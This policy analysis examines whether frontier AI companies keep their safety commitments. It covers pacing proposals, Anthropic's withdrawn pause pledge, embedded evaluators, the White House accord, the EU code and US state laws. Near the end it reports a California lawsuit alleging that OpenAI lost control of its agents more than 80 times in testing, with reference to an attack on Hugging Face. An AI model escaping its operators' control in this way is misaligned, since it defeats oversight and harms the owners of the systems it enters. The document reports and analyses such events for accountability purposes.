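Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that companies were asking the government to protect them from competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Critics also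 say that new companies could not afford to comply.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* adds an accusation about open models, which anyone can download. It says Amodei's proposals are like having a drug company design the approval process for cheap generic copies of its medicines. A company that sells access to a model can add safeguards or withdraw it after a failed test, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator with the power to block dangerous releases would therefore restrict open developers more, even if it treated everyone fairly.

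Amodei's answer is partly that the rules he proposes are limited. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require tests only for models above a compute threshold, which would spare most start-ups. The government could block a model only for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism. In his September essay, he argues that regulation is the most effective way to pace development because it covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily.

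The threshold counts against the simplest version of the charge, since a company that mainly wanted to crush small competitors would not exempt them. But it doesn't help a company just below the leaders. If every large developer may improve its models by the same amount each year, the leader stays ahead, just as a leading country does if everyone resumes in the same order after a pause. Amodei has said that pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". That makes his plan easier for the leaders to accept, so their support for it is weaker evidence that they are sincere.

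He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Support for a rule that slowed the most advanced model first and let others catch up would be stronger evidence, because neither a wish to raise rivals' costs nor fear of being undercut would explain it. No leading developer has proposed such a rule.

### Staying ahead of China while slowing down

In May 2026, four months before Amodei's call for pacing, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urged the United States to tighten chip controls and secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It argued that in a close race, companies release models without enough testing and governments hesitate to regulate. Amodei still holds both positions. In November he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and called for safety talks with China while "holding the line on export controls".

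The two aims are consistent if the purpose of the lead is to give the United States time to slow down. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and takes 18 months to make its next 12 months of progress, while China continues at its usual speed. The American lead shrinks to six months. If it had started at six months, the two countries would finish level. Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months", so by that estimate the United States could not slow down for long unless China slowed too. Chip controls could allow a longer slowdown by holding China back.

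They fit together less well when China has to agree. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's essay, and finds that Amodei expects the laggard to keep racing and relies on chip controls to stop it. In that model, a wider gap makes the laggard less willing to pause. In the winner-takes-all case, if the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the laggard will keep a pause only if the catastrophe would be at least 3.1 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the leader's chance is 90 per cent, that threshold rises to 3.7 times.

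Anthropic, by contrast, claims that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Japan's signing of the Washington Naval Treaty partly supports this claim, but the United States agreed to a smaller fleet in return, and Amodei proposes no comparable concession on chips. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

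Amodei rejects trading chips for restraint because he thinks an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI could use it for permanent repression. But the chip controls also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic sells no chips, so supporting the controls costs it little.

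## What have AI companies signed, and has it bound them?

A company risks little by supporting limits on its competitors, so the promises it makes about its own conduct are a better guide to what it will accept. The leading developers have made many such promises since 2023. Some are only published policies, which the company can rewrite at any time. Others are backed by law, so a regulator or court can penalise a breach.

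### Promises to governments, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect them from theft and publish their limitations. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's public record against its promises. Scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored at least 60 per cent.

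A low score could mean a company broke its word, or kept it without telling anyone. The commitments were vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. A high score doesn't prove the promise changed anything, because the company may have promised what it was already doing. Downs and colleagues raised the same doubt about arms treaties.

Several developers also agreed in 2023 to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models, a promise that was easier to check. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after their launch, but it was unclear whether the company had shared any before launch, when a bad result could still have delayed a release.

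At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, saying at what level it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. No one was responsible for checking compliance, and there was no penalty for a breach.

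Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with a framework of this kind, so at least eight of the 20 signatories have none. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so they were agreeing to something they already did. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the two weeks before the Paris deadline, which suggests that the deadline prompted some of these documents. The promise not to build a dangerous model is much harder to keep than the promise to publish a framework, and the best evidence about it comes from Anthropic, which had already made a similar promise of its own.

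### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which specify the safeguards a model needs at each level of ability. If models improve faster than safeguards, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

The policy changed what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that having to comply pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones. It describes the cost as reasonable, and some competitors have added similar filters.

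But that same month Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log that few employees could steal a model and that theft by them would hardly affect the risk. That may well be right, but Anthropic both set the standard and had to meet it.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

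Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Williams and Freund add that a threshold that triggers a pause gives a company a reason to deny having reached it.

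Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. If it has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for their own safety, it will delay until it matches them, as a player in an assurance game would. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Williams and Freund also point out that "highly capable" is a very high bar, since the model would have to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

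People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, who had never thought a pause likely, note that the policy had always contained an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version allowed this whenever another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework has contained a similar exception since April 2025.

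Anthropic says that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen, so it never broke the promise in practice. It kept its less demanding promise about ASL-3 but withdrew this one when it began to look burdensome. One would expect this of a company that will accept a moderate burden alone but won't risk its competitive position, though one company's record is weak evidence for a general rule. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show that a company will sometimes accept a larger burden without a matching promise from its rivals, at least for a few weeks after a public accident.

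In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first report about AI doing AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample size and the wording of the questions made the answers poor evidence of overall risk. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critical review appear, but under the policy such a review has no automatic consequence. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, according to its published version history.

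### Evaluators in the building

Since Amodei and Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, both companies have signed agreements, on rather different terms.

METR's researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report from October. OpenAI signed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

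| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block it, but can ask to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
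| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

In both cases the evaluators can tell the public how the removals affect their work. Thezvi welcomes OpenAI's programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and, by thezvi's account, did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI called the programme a first phase and said more "embedded engagements" would follow.

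Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them, whatever the contract allows.

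Another difficulty is that evaluators can depend financially on the developers they evaluate. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators are supposed to own no shares in the developer and take no funding from it. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, doesn't fit that description. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. The American Conservative reported that hiring Accenture would cost $1 billion over five years, but the Tom's Guide article describes that sum as what each company expects to invest in AI safety.

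Even well-paid and independent evaluators can't yet give much assurance that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test.

Of all the voluntary promises, this one has changed conduct most visibly, at least at Anthropic. The company kept it by letting METR in, which no law required, about a month before its main rival, OpenAI, signed any comparable contract. Anthropic gave up some secrecy and risked embarrassing reports, a much smaller sacrifice than a pause would require.

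### An accord without an auditor

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. Each committed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
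- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, how it is tested.

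Companies had already started to meet some of these terms. More than two weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. The accord is a bigger commitment for any signatory that had made no such promise, so the conduct of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI will be a better test of whether it has any effect.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines for that test, which officials and the companies agreed to at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for keeping its models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim to" have its board committee review compliance. A company that misses these dates will not be fined, but it will face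 bad publicity and may anger the president.

The text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. The task force was created on 4 October, so its report is due in early February, just after the companies' last deadline and a few weeks after Democrats take control of Congress. A company that wants to avoid such a law has a reason to comply at least until then.

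### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice on how to meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, developers should assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

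Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the act whether or not they sign. A company that signs gets a recognised way to show that it is complying, while one that refuses has to show it some other way and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, though Google complained that the act and the code might slow down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, particularly on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

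The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million. If it stood to gain $200 million by skipping a required safeguard, a fine of that size would deter it if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than one in three.

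Most of the large signatories already had safety frameworks, so signing probably changed less for them than it might seem from the list of names. But the code does limit their freedom to abandon those frameworks later. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new document, but it can't end its obligations under the AI Act that way.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, which makes their own promises binding. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, call the law the first in the country to regulate frontier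 developers.

A company can therefore break the law by breaking its own promise, although the state lets the company write most of that promise. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from removing its pause, but a company would be taking a risk if it kept a pledge on its website and quietly ignored it.

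The first accusation came within weeks, in February, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by breaking its own safety commitments in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size. California would have to impose the full penalty for 200 separate violations to cancel out the same $200 million gain. A finding that the company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine, because customers and plaintiffs would use the finding against it.

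New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and asked for a federal law as well.

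Illinois' SB 315 would fill the main gap in SB 53, which relies mostly on companies to report on themselves, by requiring outside audits from 2028. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in California in 2025, instead proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers that met the bodies' standards. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. A developer that feared lawsuits might join voluntarily, but certifying bodies competing for its business might be tempted to be lenient.

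### Suing over a broken promise

In California's largest case so far, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, relying on laws much older than SB 53. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. This may be partly because SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident mainly when it causes death or injury, and the known harm here was to computer systems.

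The complaint says that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major developer had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

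IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That would come to $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents against the two named OpenAI entities, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it asks for a court order changing how the company works. That order could matter most because it would impose a limit on development that OpenAI never signed.

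Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages.

If these cases succeed, voluntary promises will bind companies more than they intended, because a court could treat a false assurance about safety as a deceptive business practice. The cases could also lead companies to promise less. Lawyers who have read the California complaint would probably advise clients to replace "we will" with "we aim to", the wording that the companies got for their board reviews under the accord.

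### Does a threat of law bring signatures?

The leading American developers have taken different positions on commitments that vary in strength. The table includes California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. The bill would have required safety plans and outside audits and allowed the state to sue over serious harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU code | White House accord |
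|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs, after amendments | Signed all | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed all | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed all | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Musk supported it | Signed one chapter | Signed |

All five companies signed the accord, which has no penalties. They split over the EU code, which is backed by a statute, and over SB 1047. This roughly fits the idea that companies sign more readily when breaking a promise has few consequences. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the accord came 14 months after the code and followed a summer of accidents, and publicly refusing the president has consequences of its own.

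The threat of law mattered in Europe. Most of the companies signed in the few weeks between the code's publication and the day the act's duties began, when refusing to sign would no longer have exempted them from those duties. But Meta faced the same act and refused, so a credible legal threat is not always enough to make a company sign.

Companies' positions on SB 53 changed as the bill became harder to stop. In August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a similar federal agreement. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased that the law left a path towards federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, saying it would make official what Anthropic and other developers already did. That gave Anthropic a reason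 to support the bill, but it also means the bill would change little about how Anthropic behaved.

The strongest pressure came from an official who could refuse something a company badly wanted. In 2025 OpenAI needed the consent of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says he approved the plan after OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. OpenAI had set up a safety committee in 2024, so the agreement partly made an existing arrangement harder to abolish. The committee did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. By then the restructuring was complete and Bonta could no longer withhold his consent, so he had to go to court.
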